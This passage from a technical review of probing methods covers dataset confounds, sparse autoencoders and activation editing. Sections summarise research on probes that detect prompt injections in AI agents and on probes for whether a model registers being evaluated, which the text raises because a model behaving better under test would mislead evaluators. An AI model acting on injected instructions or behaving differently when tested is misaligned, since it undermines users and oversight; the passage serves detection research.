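If the model in the game always answers 0 or 1, a probe may score well just by detecting which digit the model is about to write. Jayabahu therefore drew two new letters for each prompt to stand for 0 and 1, which separated the answer's meaning from its spelling.

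Photographs have the same problem on a larger scale, because objects tend to appear with particular backgrounds and with each other. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on ResNet50, an image classifier. They then collected each probe's false alarms, such as images without a horse that the horse probe had wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe to separate these from other images without a horse. No image labelled as a horse was used to train this second probe, yet on average such probes detected the real object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the original probes.

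The average cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.62. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a normal probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. Their procedure probably overstates how much. The first probe selected the second probe's positive examples, so the second probe partly relearns the first one's direction, whatever that direction represents. Some false alarms may also share real traits with the object, as a donkey does with a horse.

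### Particular words

If a word always has the same value of an attribute, crossing can't separate the attribute from the word. "The" is never a verb, for instance, so a probe for grammatical category may only be identifying the word.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, tried to separate the effects of grammar and word identity statistically. They predicted the activations of BERT, a language model, from grammatical labels and a fixed vector for each word, then left out the labels or the vectors in turn. The predictions got worse in both cases, but more so without the word vectors. If the grammatical labels had worked only by identifying words, leaving them out should have made no difference.

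But the grammatical set also included word position and sentence length, so its contribution may not come entirely from grammar. A regression like this can control only for attributes that someone has listed.

Testing the probe on new words is simpler with synthetic data. In natural text, researchers can do this by splitting the vocabulary in two and filtering the training data with one half and the test data with the other, as *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) notes.

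Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, went further and replaced many of the words in ordinary English sentences with meaningless invented ones that had the same grammatical form, as Lewis Carroll did in "Jabberwocky". The grammar of each sentence stayed the same. They trained two kinds of probe on normal sentences to recover which words are grammatically linked, then tested them on the nonsense sentences.

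With one kind of probe, the share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, but BERT still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. With the other kind, which predicts how many links separate two words, BERT's lead over a simple baseline shrank by 53%, and GPT-2 did slightly worse than a rule that links each word to the next. The probes had evidently relied partly on word meaning. For example, "dog" and "barked" are likely to belong together whatever the sentence structure.

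The drop doesn't show how much grammar the models represent. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say it could reflect a weakness of the probes, which were trained only on normal sentences, where they could also use meaning. Training the probes on nonsense sentences as well would make the test fairer, but the 1,361 invented words were too few for that. The models may also process invented words less well, since they had hardly ever encountered them.

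### Length, punctuation and position

Position can reveal a label, as the question mark and the extra word did in the built questions. This happens if items with one label tend to come earlier than the others, or if the words a probe has to link are usually next to each other.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested this last case by training probes on natural text to find grammatical links, then running them on 80,000 sentences generated from a grammar. The probes were more likely to link words that were closer together. In "The mouse moves", the subject is next to its verb. In "The mouse quickly and silently moves", three words separate them, which lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

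Adverbs increase the distance between subject and verb without adding a noun. "The mouse by the cat moves" also increases the distance, but the probe could wrongly identify "cat" as the subject. Using adverbs let the researchers measure the effect of distance separately. Natural text rarely allows this, because longer sentences usually contain more nouns.

The clearest example of length and position as confounds comes from AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as email and web browsers. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Researchers train probes to detect injections from the agent's activations. They usually take positive examples from moments when the agent has just read an injection, and negative examples from other moments in the same runs.

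Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that a classifier could pass this test without access to the model. They gave it four numbers describing the position in the conversation and three describing the length of the texts. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00. With the four position numbers alone, it reached 0.80 to 0.86. In this dataset, injections appear at predictable points in the conversation and make the text longer.

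Kale and Vishwanath then added two kinds of harmless example to the training data. A *clean twin* is the same moment in the same task without the injection, so it has the same position. A *look-alike* contains a harmless notice in the attacker's formatting. These are the shares of harmless cases that the probe wrongly flagged, as medians over six models:

| Added to the training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
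|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Both | 16% | 9% |

Twins mostly remove the position cue, and look-alikes mostly remove the formatting cue, so a designer needs both. But in applications that the probe had not seen in training, the final version flagged only 58% of injections without special formatting, compared with 89% for the same classifier trained on the standard data. Part of this drop is due to the placement of the threshold, because the new probe's scores were lower overall in those applications.

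Splitting matched pairs between the training and test sets can also distort a probe's score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset of paired items that are nearly identical but have opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, the probe scored 24.4%, far below chance, because each test item resembled a training item with the opposite label. Keeping both items of each pair on the same side of the split raised the score to 56%.

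*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) uses a stricter split for sentences about people. It crosses 340 contexts, such as a profession in a particular sentence frame, with pairs of descriptions such as "man" and "woman". The two sentences in a pair always stay on the same side of the split, and no context occurs in both training and testing, so the probe can't succeed by recognising the context.

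### The layout of a test question

Some researchers use probes to find out whether a model represents that it is being tested. If a model behaved better during tests than in ordinary use, the test results would be misleading. These probes are usually trained on benchmark questions, labelled "evaluation", and requests from real conversations, labelled "deployment". But benchmark questions also look different from real requests. For example, many list four possible answers.

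Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, published in March 2026, crossed the two attributes using four sets of prompts:

- Evaluation in benchmark format: questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.
- Evaluation in casual format: the first line of each dialogue in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.
- Deployment in casual format: the first message of conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats with AI systems.
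- Deployment in benchmark format: ShareGPT requests that the language model DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

The benchmark questions were originally much longer than the chat requests, with medians of 248 and 113 characters. Devbunova sorted the questions into 30 length ranges and drew as many requests as questions from each range, which left 1,076 items of each kind. This makes length useless as a cue, but it also makes long chat requests more common in the sample than in real use.

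The probes read the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions and casual requests only, and the other on all four sets. The table shows how often each probe answered "evaluation" at layer 24:

| Prompts | Correct answer | Usual training | Crossed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual lines | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
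| ShareGPT requests | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT requests in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to detect the format. It labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluation and none of the MuTual lines, with almost the same results at every layer tested. Formal language did not explain this, because the probe labelled almost none of the requests as evaluation when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in an academic tone but left them in free form.

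The rewriting introduced another confound, because DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an answer, which real benchmark questions don't contain. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. A confound can therefore hide another confound as well as inflate a score.

Crossed training cut the errors on rewritten requests from 94.5% to 7.2%. Devbunova concludes that the probe learned to distinguish evaluation from deployment once format no longer revealed which was which. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against the usual probe, because the four sets also come from different sources, which the probe could have learned to recognise instead. ShareGPT supplied all the deployment prompts and none of the evaluation prompts. The MuTual lines are also shorter than the rest, and only the rewritten requests passed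 through DeepSeek-V3.

Its perfect score on MuTual supports the same conclusion. The first line of a dialogue, without the question that follows, has little in it that would identify it as part of a test. Devbunova describes this set as a proxy, and the rewritten requests are also a proxy. The probe also labelled none of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation, although researchers wrote both collections to test models. All of these results come from a single model, so format might matter more or less in other models.

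### The sentences that frame every item

Another way to build such a probe is to put different instructions around the same task. One version tells the model that supervisors are watching a trial, and the other tells it that an ordinary user is waiting for help. The probe's direction is the difference between the model's average activations on the two versions. The task text is the same in both, so its topic and format can't explain the direction.

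The wording of the instructions can still produce a high score. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, and paired them in all 36 possible ways. Two probe directions built from the same pair of framings, but with different tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs had an average cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

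The first figure is so high because subtraction removes nearly everything the two versions of a task share, leaving the effect of the framing. A single task was enough to recover almost the same direction as the full set, so a researcher who checked the direction only by repeating the experiment on new tasks would have found it extremely reliable.

The directions do share something, since unrelated directions in a space this large would have a cosine near 0. Noël calculates that 27.3% of the variation in the directions is common to all framings, 39.9% is specific to the evaluation text and 31.5% to the deployment text. The shared part might represent evaluation or some other difference between the two groups of framings.

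#### The trend that changes sign

Two earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models distinguish evaluation from deployment more clearly. Noël scored each direction by how well it separated 400 new prompts, using the best layer's AUROC minus 0.5. The main comparison used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Across the 36 framings, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, a range that includes the results of both earlier studies. The correlation was positive for 21 framings and negative for 15.

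Three framings with the same evaluation text show how little has to change:

| Deployment text | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent halfway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

With only four models, a correlation can easily be large by chance. Noël therefore split the 400 prompts in half many times and recalculated each framing's trend on each half. The trends from the two halves had a correlation of 0.87 after an adjustment for the smaller samples. So each framing's trend is stable for these four models, though this doesn't show that it would continue in others. Trends also went in both directions in two more model families, Qwen3 (67% positive) and OLMo-2 (83% positive).

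#### Why more items don't help

More test items make each number in the table more precise. But the smallest model would still score below the largest with the first deployment text and above it with the third, because the models respond differently to the wording. Only additional framings can average out these differences.

Noël expresses this with a formula for reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models. For k framings and n blocks of items, it is

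σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × framing)/k + σ²(model × item)/n + σ²(rest)/(kn)].

Each σ² is a variance. The model × framing variance measures how much the differences between models change with the framing, and the model × item variance measures how much they change with the items. Noël's results imply that the model × framing variance is about 46 times the variance between models, and the model × item variance about 3.4 times.

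With one framing and unlimited items, the last two terms disappear but the 46 remains, so reliability can't exceed 1/47, or about 0.02. With unlimited framings and the four blocks of items that Noël used, it can reach 1/(1 + 3.4/4), or 0.54. Averaging over framings therefore raises reliability a lot, while averaging over items barely changes it.

A common target for reliability is 0.80, which no number of framings would reach for these four models without more items as well. Noël estimates that about 9 framings would be enough if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. The OLMo-2 models, whose measured differences are larger, would need 10. Writing new texts helps more than recombining the same few. The 36 combinations contain only six texts of each kind, so treating them as independent would give a reliability of 0.63, when the correct figure is 0.26.

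These estimates all come from a few models and from framings that one researcher wrote, and the numbers varied considerably between model families. The lesson also applies to attributes such as tense. If a researcher builds a tense direction from one template, adding thousands of sentences from that template will not show whether another template would give the same direction.

### What a classifier on surface cues can reveal

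Noël also tested whether the 400 scoring prompts could be sorted into evaluation prompts and real requests without a language model. A classifier given only the words in each prompt separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, while length alone reached 0.595. The evaluation prompts were multiple-choice questions and contained words such as "choices", whereas the real requests contained words such as "write" and "me". Any direction that responds to this difference will score well.

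Such a result shows that a cue is available, but the probe may not use it. The comparison also somewhat favors the classifier, which was trained on the scoring prompts' own labels. Noël therefore added a control that randomly reverses which half of each training pair counts as positive and keeps the rest of the procedure the same. On data from one of the earlier studies, the meaningless directions this produced reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

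Probes can also pass this kind of check. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording to test probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three classifiers that received only the text. The activations must therefore contain information that those classifiers couldn't extract from the text.

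How much a probe seems to add over a simple baseline can depend on the test data. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), word counts ranked problems by difficulty almost as well as a probe did on the official test set, so the probe would have seemed to add very little if tested only there. On 497 further problems, word counts did much worse.

### Confounds that survive a fully crossed dataset

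Crossing removes correlations only between the attributes that the designer has listed. Some confounds are outside its reach:

- **The marks of the attribute itself.** In a crossed dataset, "did" and "barked" are still always past. Testing on new verbs, or training on statements and testing on questions, makes such marks less useful to the probe.

- **The origin of the items.** If a different source or writer supplies each combination, as in Devbunova's four sets, the probe can identify the source. Taking all combinations from the same source avoids this, but some sources don't contain all of them, and a model that rewrites the missing ones may leave its own traces.
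- **Whatever stays the same in every item.** A fixed template can't predict the label, so it can't raise the score by itself. It can still determine which direction the probe finds.

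## Does a recoverable attribute show how the model is organised or what it uses?

A probe may recover tense from a model on new verbs and in new templates, with no surface cue that explains its score. Even then, most of the model's activations may encode other things, and the model may not use tense at all. Researchers test for these possibilities separately.

### Why a random network can pass

Kutluozen and colleagues use a random-features argument to explain why a linear probe can succeed on an untrained network. Each unit of a network with random weights computes an arbitrary nonlinear function of the image, and the probe takes a weighted sum of these functions. With enough different functions, the sum can approximate almost any smooth function of the image, including the position of an object.

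The proof puts a number on "enough". Take k attributes and a network with at least

d = k K² R² / (ε δ)

random units. With probability 1 − δ or more, some linear readout recovers the attributes with an average squared error of at most ε. K is the largest output a unit can have, and R measures how complicated the attributes are as functions of the image. Halving the error therefore takes at most twice as many units.

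The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. A probe must still learn them from a limited number of labelled images, and R may be very large for a small object in a busy scene. A pretrained network can therefore beat a random one at the sizes researchers use.

A probe can also recover an attribute that accounts for little of the variation in a representation. Suppose a model has 100 uncorrelated activations with equal variance for each image. Two of them are an object's horizontal and vertical position, and the other 98 are unrelated to it. A linear probe recovers the position perfectly, although position accounts for only 2% of the variation.

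### Three tests of organisation

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three measurements to report next to a probe's score.

*Reverse R²* is the share of the activations' variation that a linear regression on the labels explains. In the example above it is 0.02. Even a well-organised network usually can't reach 1, because predictions made from 12 labels can vary along at most 12 directions. The maximum is the share of variation along the 12 directions in which the activations vary most (their leading principal components). Dividing reverse R² by this maximum makes networks easier to compare.

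*Spectral concentration* measures whether the attributes lie along those leading components. The researcher takes as many components as there are attributes, rescales them to the same variance, and averages the share of each component's variance that the labels explain.

*Transfer* measures whether a probe trained on one kind of image works on another. To test this, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, which has 10,000 layouts of four people and two animals, each drawn in two styles, WestWorld and AquaWorld. The animals are two horses in WestWorld and a dolphin and a turtle in AquaWorld. They probed for the 12 coordinates of the people and animals.

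### Results on drawn scenes and photographs

On SVG-World, a linear probe recovered the 12 coordinates from the pretrained encoder DINOv3 with an average R² of 0.88. Predicting the activations from the coordinates gave an R² of 0.18, so the coordinates accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the activations. For an untrained copy of the network, the two values were 0.33 and 0.02.

The untrained network's probe score of 0.33 is too low because its activations vary much less than the pretrained network's, so the same penalty on the probe's weights restricts its probe more. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose the penalty separately for each network, the probe scores were 0.91 for the pretrained network and 0.66 for the untrained one, and reverse R² hardly changed. Pretraining therefore made less difference to what a probe could recover than it first appeared to, but it made the share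 of variation that follows the labels about eight times as large.

The table shows DINOv3's results on five sets of images, with the pretrained network first and the untrained one second. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, each with 40 labels, such as whether the person wears glasses. The CelebA probes used the fixed penalty, so the untrained network's score of 0.07 may also be too low.

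| Images | Probe R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
| CelebA | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |

On the last three datasets, the untrained network has the higher reverse R². These images show a single object, and its position, size and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels. The labels explain 84% of the variation in the raw pixels of 3D Shapes, compared with 17% for SVG-World. A random network that stays close to its input preserves this structure, and on dSprites most of the network's variation lies along one or two directions. A high reverse R² therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything, so computing the same figure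 for the pixels is a useful check.

The reversal also depends on the encoder and on how the labels are coded. CLIP's pretrained encoder scored higher than its untrained copy on dSprites (0.17 against 0.09) but much lower on 3D Shapes (0.15 against 0.90). DINOv3's untrained network scored 0.56 higher than the pretrained one on 3D Shapes, but when Kutluozen and colleagues coded every attribute as a single number, the pretrained network scored 0.08 higher.

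Spectral concentration distinguished the pretrained DINOv3 from the untrained one more clearly on SVG-World, where it was 0.26 for the pretrained network and 0.03 for the untrained one. The pretrained network's first 17 components contained 90% of the variation that the labels could predict, while the untrained networks needed 55 to 59 components to reach the same share.

The directions partly carried over to a new style, but the scale of the predictions did not. On activations averaged over the whole image, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles, compared with 0.51 and 0.23 for the untrained network. Kutluozen and colleagues had to rescale the predictions on half of the new style's images, and R² was then only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. For CLIP, the untrained encoder transferred almost as well as the pretrained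 one (0.31 against 0.34), so transfer between these two styles does not always come from training.

Low reverse scores are also partly to be expected. The scenes in SVG-World vary in the direction each person faces and in skin colour, which the 12 coordinates don't capture, so activations that vary with either one lower the reverse score. A general-purpose encoder can also be expected to represent more than the attributes a researcher chose to list. Within the DINOv3 family, going from the small to the large model raised the probe's R² from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered reverse R² from 0.26 to 0.17.

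Reverse R² also depends on how the model is trained. In the simulation with two known quantities, training without the penalty on large weights lowered reverse R² from 0.99 to 0.78, although a probe still recovered both quantities perfectly. The penalty discourages reading a quantity from a direction with little variance, and Kutluozen and colleagues see no comparable pressure in how DINOv3 learns.

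Reverse R² and spectral concentration measure variance, so they can miss an attribute that takes up only a few low-variance directions, however important it is to the model's output. They also give a low score to an attribute that the network represents accurately but along a curve. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude only that the listed attributes don't dominate these representations, which may still be organised in other ways.

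### New combinations of familiar attributes

A more practical test of organisation is to hold out some combinations of attributes. If a network represents colour in the same way for every shape, a probe trained without red spheres should still identify their colour. Kutluozen and colleagues held out half of the combinations of two attributes in dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D, and DINOv3's scores stayed within 0.01 of those in the table. This is a mild test, because the remaining combinations cover every value many times.

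Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, worked out what a network's activations must look like if linear probes are to pass much harder tests. They set three conditions:

1. The probes can in principle give every combination of values its correct labels.
2. Probes trained on any permitted selection of combinations classify all the others correctly.
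3. Probes trained on different permitted selections assign the same probabilities to every image.

With k two-valued attributes, a permitted selection can consist of just one starting combination and the k combinations that differ from it in one attribute. For ten attributes, that is 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations.

Uselis and colleagues prove from these conditions that each activation vector is a sum with one part per attribute, so changing red to blue adds the same vector whatever the shape. They also prove that the vectors for changing different attributes are at right angles to each other.

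The proof uses the fact that an unpenalised linear probe moves towards the boundary with the widest gap. Under the third condition, every training item lies exactly on the edge of that gap. Changing the shape therefore can't change the colour probe's output, and both results follow.

A small example shows why the angle matters. A blue cube is at (0, 0), a red cube is at (1, 0), and changing a cube to a sphere adds (0, 1). The probe trains on these two cubes and the blue sphere at (0, 1). The line that separates red from blue with the widest gap is where the first coordinate is 0.5. The held-out red sphere, at (1, 1), is on the correct side of that line.

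If changing a cube to a sphere adds (−1, 1) instead, the blue sphere is at (−1, 1) and the widest gap is still around 0.5. But the red sphere is at (0, 1), so the probe classifies it as blue. The colour is still recoverable, since the two numbers add up to 1 for red objects and 0 for blue ones. A probe trained on all four combinations would learn this rule and score perfectly, so its score would not reveal the weakness.

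The theorem requires exact right angles mainly because of the third condition. If changing the shape added (−0.2, 1), the red sphere would be at (0.8, 1) and the probe would still classify it correctly, but with less confidence. Uselis and colleagues call the third condition an idealisation that real networks may satisfy only roughly. A network can therefore generalise to new combinations without the theorem's exact geometry.

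#### How close are real encoders?

Uselis and colleagues tested encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on dSprites, MPI3D and PUG-Animal, a set of realistic computer-generated animal images. They estimated each attribute value's contribution to the activations by averaging the activations for all images with that value, then measured how well sums of these contributions reproduced the activations. The R² was 0.4 to 0.6 for the pretrained encoders, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a randomly initialised encoder. The average cosine between the directions of different attributes was about 0.1 for the pretrained encoders and 0.32 for the random one, where 0 would mean the directions were at right angles.

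These figures are higher than the reverse R² of Kutluozen and colleagues, and here the random encoder is behind on dSprites as well. The measures differ because Uselis and colleagues first kept only the part of the activations that the probes use, then rescaled it so that a few strong directions could not dominate. An encoder can therefore arrange colour and shape tidily within a representation whose variation mostly has other causes.

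They also trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on other combinations. On all three datasets, encoders whose activations were closer to a sum of parts did better on the new combinations. This is a correlation across existing models, so another factor, such as better training data, could be improving both. The theorem assumes a fixed encoder and considers only the probe's training data, but the encoder's own training data may lack the same combinations.

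### When attributes outnumber dimensions

Uselis and colleagues also prove that linear probes can recover every combination of k attributes only if the representation has at least k dimensions. Images in dSprites have only a handful of attributes, so an encoder with hundreds of dimensions has more than enough. But a language model may represent far more attributes than it has dimensions, which is possible if only a few are present at a time. This is called *superposition*.

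In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties that are easy to confuse under superposition. An attribute is linearly *represented* if its presence adds a fixed direction to the activations, and linearly *accessible* if a linear probe can recover it. An attribute can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible.

In a simple example, two activations represent three attributes, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Each attribute has a strength between 0 and 1, and at most two are present at once. The label is whether the first attribute's strength exceeds 0.5. In the training data, the first attribute occurs only with the second, which also occurs with the third. A probe that checks whether the first activation exceeds 0.5 is therefore always right on these data.

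The held-out test combines the first and third attributes. At strengths 0.9 and 0.6, the activations are (0.9 − 0.6, −0.6), or (0.3, −0.6). The probe reads 0.3 and gives the wrong answer. But the activations still determine both strengths, because any other permitted pair of attributes would need a negative strength to produce them. A method that searches for the pair that fits can therefore recover both strengths exactly, but that search is not linear.

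Linear methods need more dimensions than nonlinear ones, and the gap grows with the number of attributes present at once. For a million attributes with 100 present at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000. Both figures leave out constant factors, so they show how differently the two requirements grow rather than exactly how many dimensions a given model would need.

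Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on generated activations with 50 to 10,000 attributes, always holding out some combinations of attributes. Their reference method was FISTA, an algorithm that takes each activation vector separately and searches for a few directions that add up to it. When FISTA was given the true directions, its codes supported about 97% accuracy on held-out combinations for every number of attributes tested, so superposition itself did not make the problem unsolvable.

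The difficulty was finding the directions. A version of FISTA that had to learn the directions still beat the linear probe with up to 500 attributes, at 92% accuracy against 83%, but fell behind with more. SAEs gave no consistent advantage over probing the raw activations at any size. Their codes remained worse than the linear probe even with more training data, whereas the FISTA version recovered 100 attributes almost perfectly from 1,000 samples.

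Barin-Pacela and colleagues looked for the fault in the SAEs by keeping each SAE's learned directions and using FISTA to compute the features instead. This hardly helped, because many of the directions were wrong, and no method of computing the features could correct them.

They also tried the FISTA version on real language models. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, its codes averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for probes on the raw activations and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. On Pythia-70M, its lead over raw activations was 0.17 points, about the size of the statistical error. None of these tasks holds out a combination of attributes, so the results show that the method runs at this scale but don't test whether it fixes the failure it was meant to fix.

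A probe may therefore fail on held-out combinations for at least two reasons. The network may represent the attribute differently in each context, as the study of binding in CLIP suggests, or it may represent it consistently in a space too crowded for a linear readout. Trying a nonlinear method on the same held-out items helps to distinguish these explanations.

### Attributes that a model keeps without needing them

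None of these measurements shows whether the attribute affects what the model does. The tense experiment of Ravichander and colleagues suggests that it may not. They ran the same test on subject and object number. A probe recovered subject number with 78.8% accuracy from an encoder trained only on sentences with singular subjects, and with 79.5% accuracy from one trained on mixed sentences. For object number, the figures were 75.5% and 76.1%.

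These controls are imperfect. Ravichander and colleagues fixed only the main verb's tense, so other verbs could still vary, and their automatic labels sometimes disagreed with the standard ones. The data therefore probably included some sentences with the wrong value.

Ravichander and colleagues removed this doubt with an artificial task. They generated strings of the letters *a* and *b*, and trained a network to decide whether two strings begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* at a random place after the first letter in a randomly chosen half of the strings. The *c* was unrelated to the answer and to the rest of the string, but a probe still detected it in the network's representation at well above chance.

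Networks with fewer units kept less information about the *c*, while their accuracy on the task stayed about the same. This may be because training doesn't push a network with spare capacity to discard information irrelevant to the task. The effect didn't depend on a powerful probe, since small probes also detected the letter and larger ones were not reliably better.

Ravichander and colleagues therefore consider a negative probing result more informative than a positive one. Even a negative result should be interpreted cautiously under superposition, because a linear probe can fail to recover an attribute that is present.

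One alternative is to remove the attribute from the activations and measure how the model's behaviour changes, as *Amnesic Probing* proposes. If performance stays the same after a complete removal, the model didn't need the attribute. If performance drops, the model may have used the attribute, or the removal may have damaged other information encoded in the same directions.

### Features that match a label but control nothing

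A close match between an SAE feature and an attribute doesn't settle the question of use either. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small two-layer transformers on three artificial languages whose rules they had written:

- Dyck-2, which consists of correctly matched round and square brackets.
- Expr, arithmetic expressions in which the operator comes before its operands, as in "add 3 4".
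- A fragment of English with ten words for each of six parts of speech.

All the models produced valid strings more than 99% of the time. To write a valid expression in Expr, a model has to keep track of how many operands are still missing. After "add 3", for example, it has to write exactly one more expression.

SAEs trained on the first layer's output had features for many such attributes. One feature's activation had a correlation of 0.972 with whether exactly one more expression was needed. In the English model, the correlation was 0.985 for an adjective feature and 0.999 for an adverb feature.

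Menon and colleagues then held each feature at a fixed value while the model generated text. They expected that turning up the Expr feature would make the model finish after one more expression. But in each of the examples they list, the model produced as many expressions as the input required, whether they set the feature to zero, its maximum or minus its maximum. In the English model, an adjective must be followed by a noun, so changing the adjective feature should change which words come next if the model uses it. Setting it to 11 different values left the mix of words and the share of grammatical sentences essentially unchanged.

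The result shows that a feature can correlate almost perfectly with an attribute without controlling the model's output, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the attribute. The SAE with the adjective feature allowed up to 128 features to be active at once, for activations of only 128 numbers. Other features could easily have carried the same information and outweighed the one that Menon and colleagues changed. They also never set the feature above its normal maximum, whereas Mueller and colleagues set theirs as high as five times the maximum and did find effects.

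Menon and colleagues tried to solve the problem by training SAEs differently. They took two similar tokens from the same sequence and mixed their features in a proportion such as 70% to 30%. The new training objective penalised the SAE if the model's output on the mixed features differed from the same mixture of its outputs for the two tokens, so features had to have orderly effects on what the model predicts.

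With this objective, the English SAEs had features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that changed the output as expected. But once a feature noticeably shifted the mix of words, the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply. The method found no such features for nouns or in the other two languages. Menon and colleagues point out that the method favours attributes with a nearly linear effect on the output. The same kind of word always follows an adjective, but what can follow a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object, which has to be determined from earlier words.

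### Editing a known attribute

A researcher can show that a model uses an attribute by changing the attribute's value in the activations and checking whether the output changes as it would if the input had changed. Klerings and colleagues did something similar when they steered tense. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) explicitly compared the effect of such edits with that of a real change of input in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*.

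Researchers gave GPT-2 prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Each prompt has three attributes: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which of them comes first. Earlier research had identified 26 attention heads (the separate units of the model's attention layers) that take part in this task.

From 20,000 prompts, Makelov and colleagues computed one vector for each attribute value. The vector for "Mary" as the single name is the average activation over all prompts in which Mary has that role, minus the average over all prompts. To change Mary to Anna, they added

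vector(Anna) − vector(Mary)

to the activations of a group of heads. They counted the edit as correct if the model's next word was the same as when they copied in the activations from a prompt that really contained Anna. The test prompts used new names, objects, places and sentence wording.

Edits made with these labelled vectors changed the intended attributes accurately and mostly left the others alone. When Makelov and colleagues instead described each prompt by its first, second and third names, the vectors approximated the activations poorly, although this description contains the same facts. The difference in fit shows that the model's activations are organised more by the names' roles than by their order. Plain averages are adequate only because the attributes varied independently. For correlated attributes, Makelov and colleagues recommend a regression.

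#### Can SAE features make the same edits?

Makelov and colleagues used the labelled vectors as a standard for judging SAEs. They allowed an SAE to remove one feature and add one, and measured how much of the activation this replaced. Without this measure, an SAE could succeed by overwriting the whole activation, for instance if it had one feature for each complete prompt.

Ordinary SAEs did markedly worse than the labelled vectors. Two newer types, gated and TopK SAEs, came close, especially when Makelov and colleagues picked the features that worked best for each edit. Picking features by how well they matched the labels gave weaker results, so again the features that best matched an attribute were not always the best for controlling it. All of these SAEs were trained on the task's own prompts, and ordinary SAEs trained on general web text did even worse.

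Two smaller experiments had mixed results. For prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1705 to the year 17", swapping two SAE features gave the intended prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% without a change. The other experiment used a small model trained on children's stories and a prompt about a child who loves an animal and a sport. Labelled vectors changed the animal with 73% accuracy, close to the 77% from copying real activations, and accuracy on the sport fell only from 85.5% to 82.8%. SAEs trained on general stories could not match this even when Makelov and colleagues changed eight features at once.

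Editing is more convincing than holding a single feature fixed because it replaces the old value as well as adding the new one, and because it acts on heads that earlier experiments had shown to matter. But it takes a lot of preparation to learn which attributes the model might use and where. So far the method has worked on short prompts built from templates.

Makelov and colleagues also found an attribute that the model used but their SAEs largely missed. One attention head carries both the name that appears once and the name that is repeated, and removing either affects the model's answer about equally. At one of the better settings, the SAEs had a matching feature for up to 85% of the names in the single role but at most 10% of those in the repeated role. The single names have slightly larger vectors in this head, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank those vectors, the SAEs found more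 features for the repeated names. An SAE may therefore lack a feature for an attribute only because a stronger attribute shares the same activations.

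## Do results on synthetic data hold for natural text and photographs?

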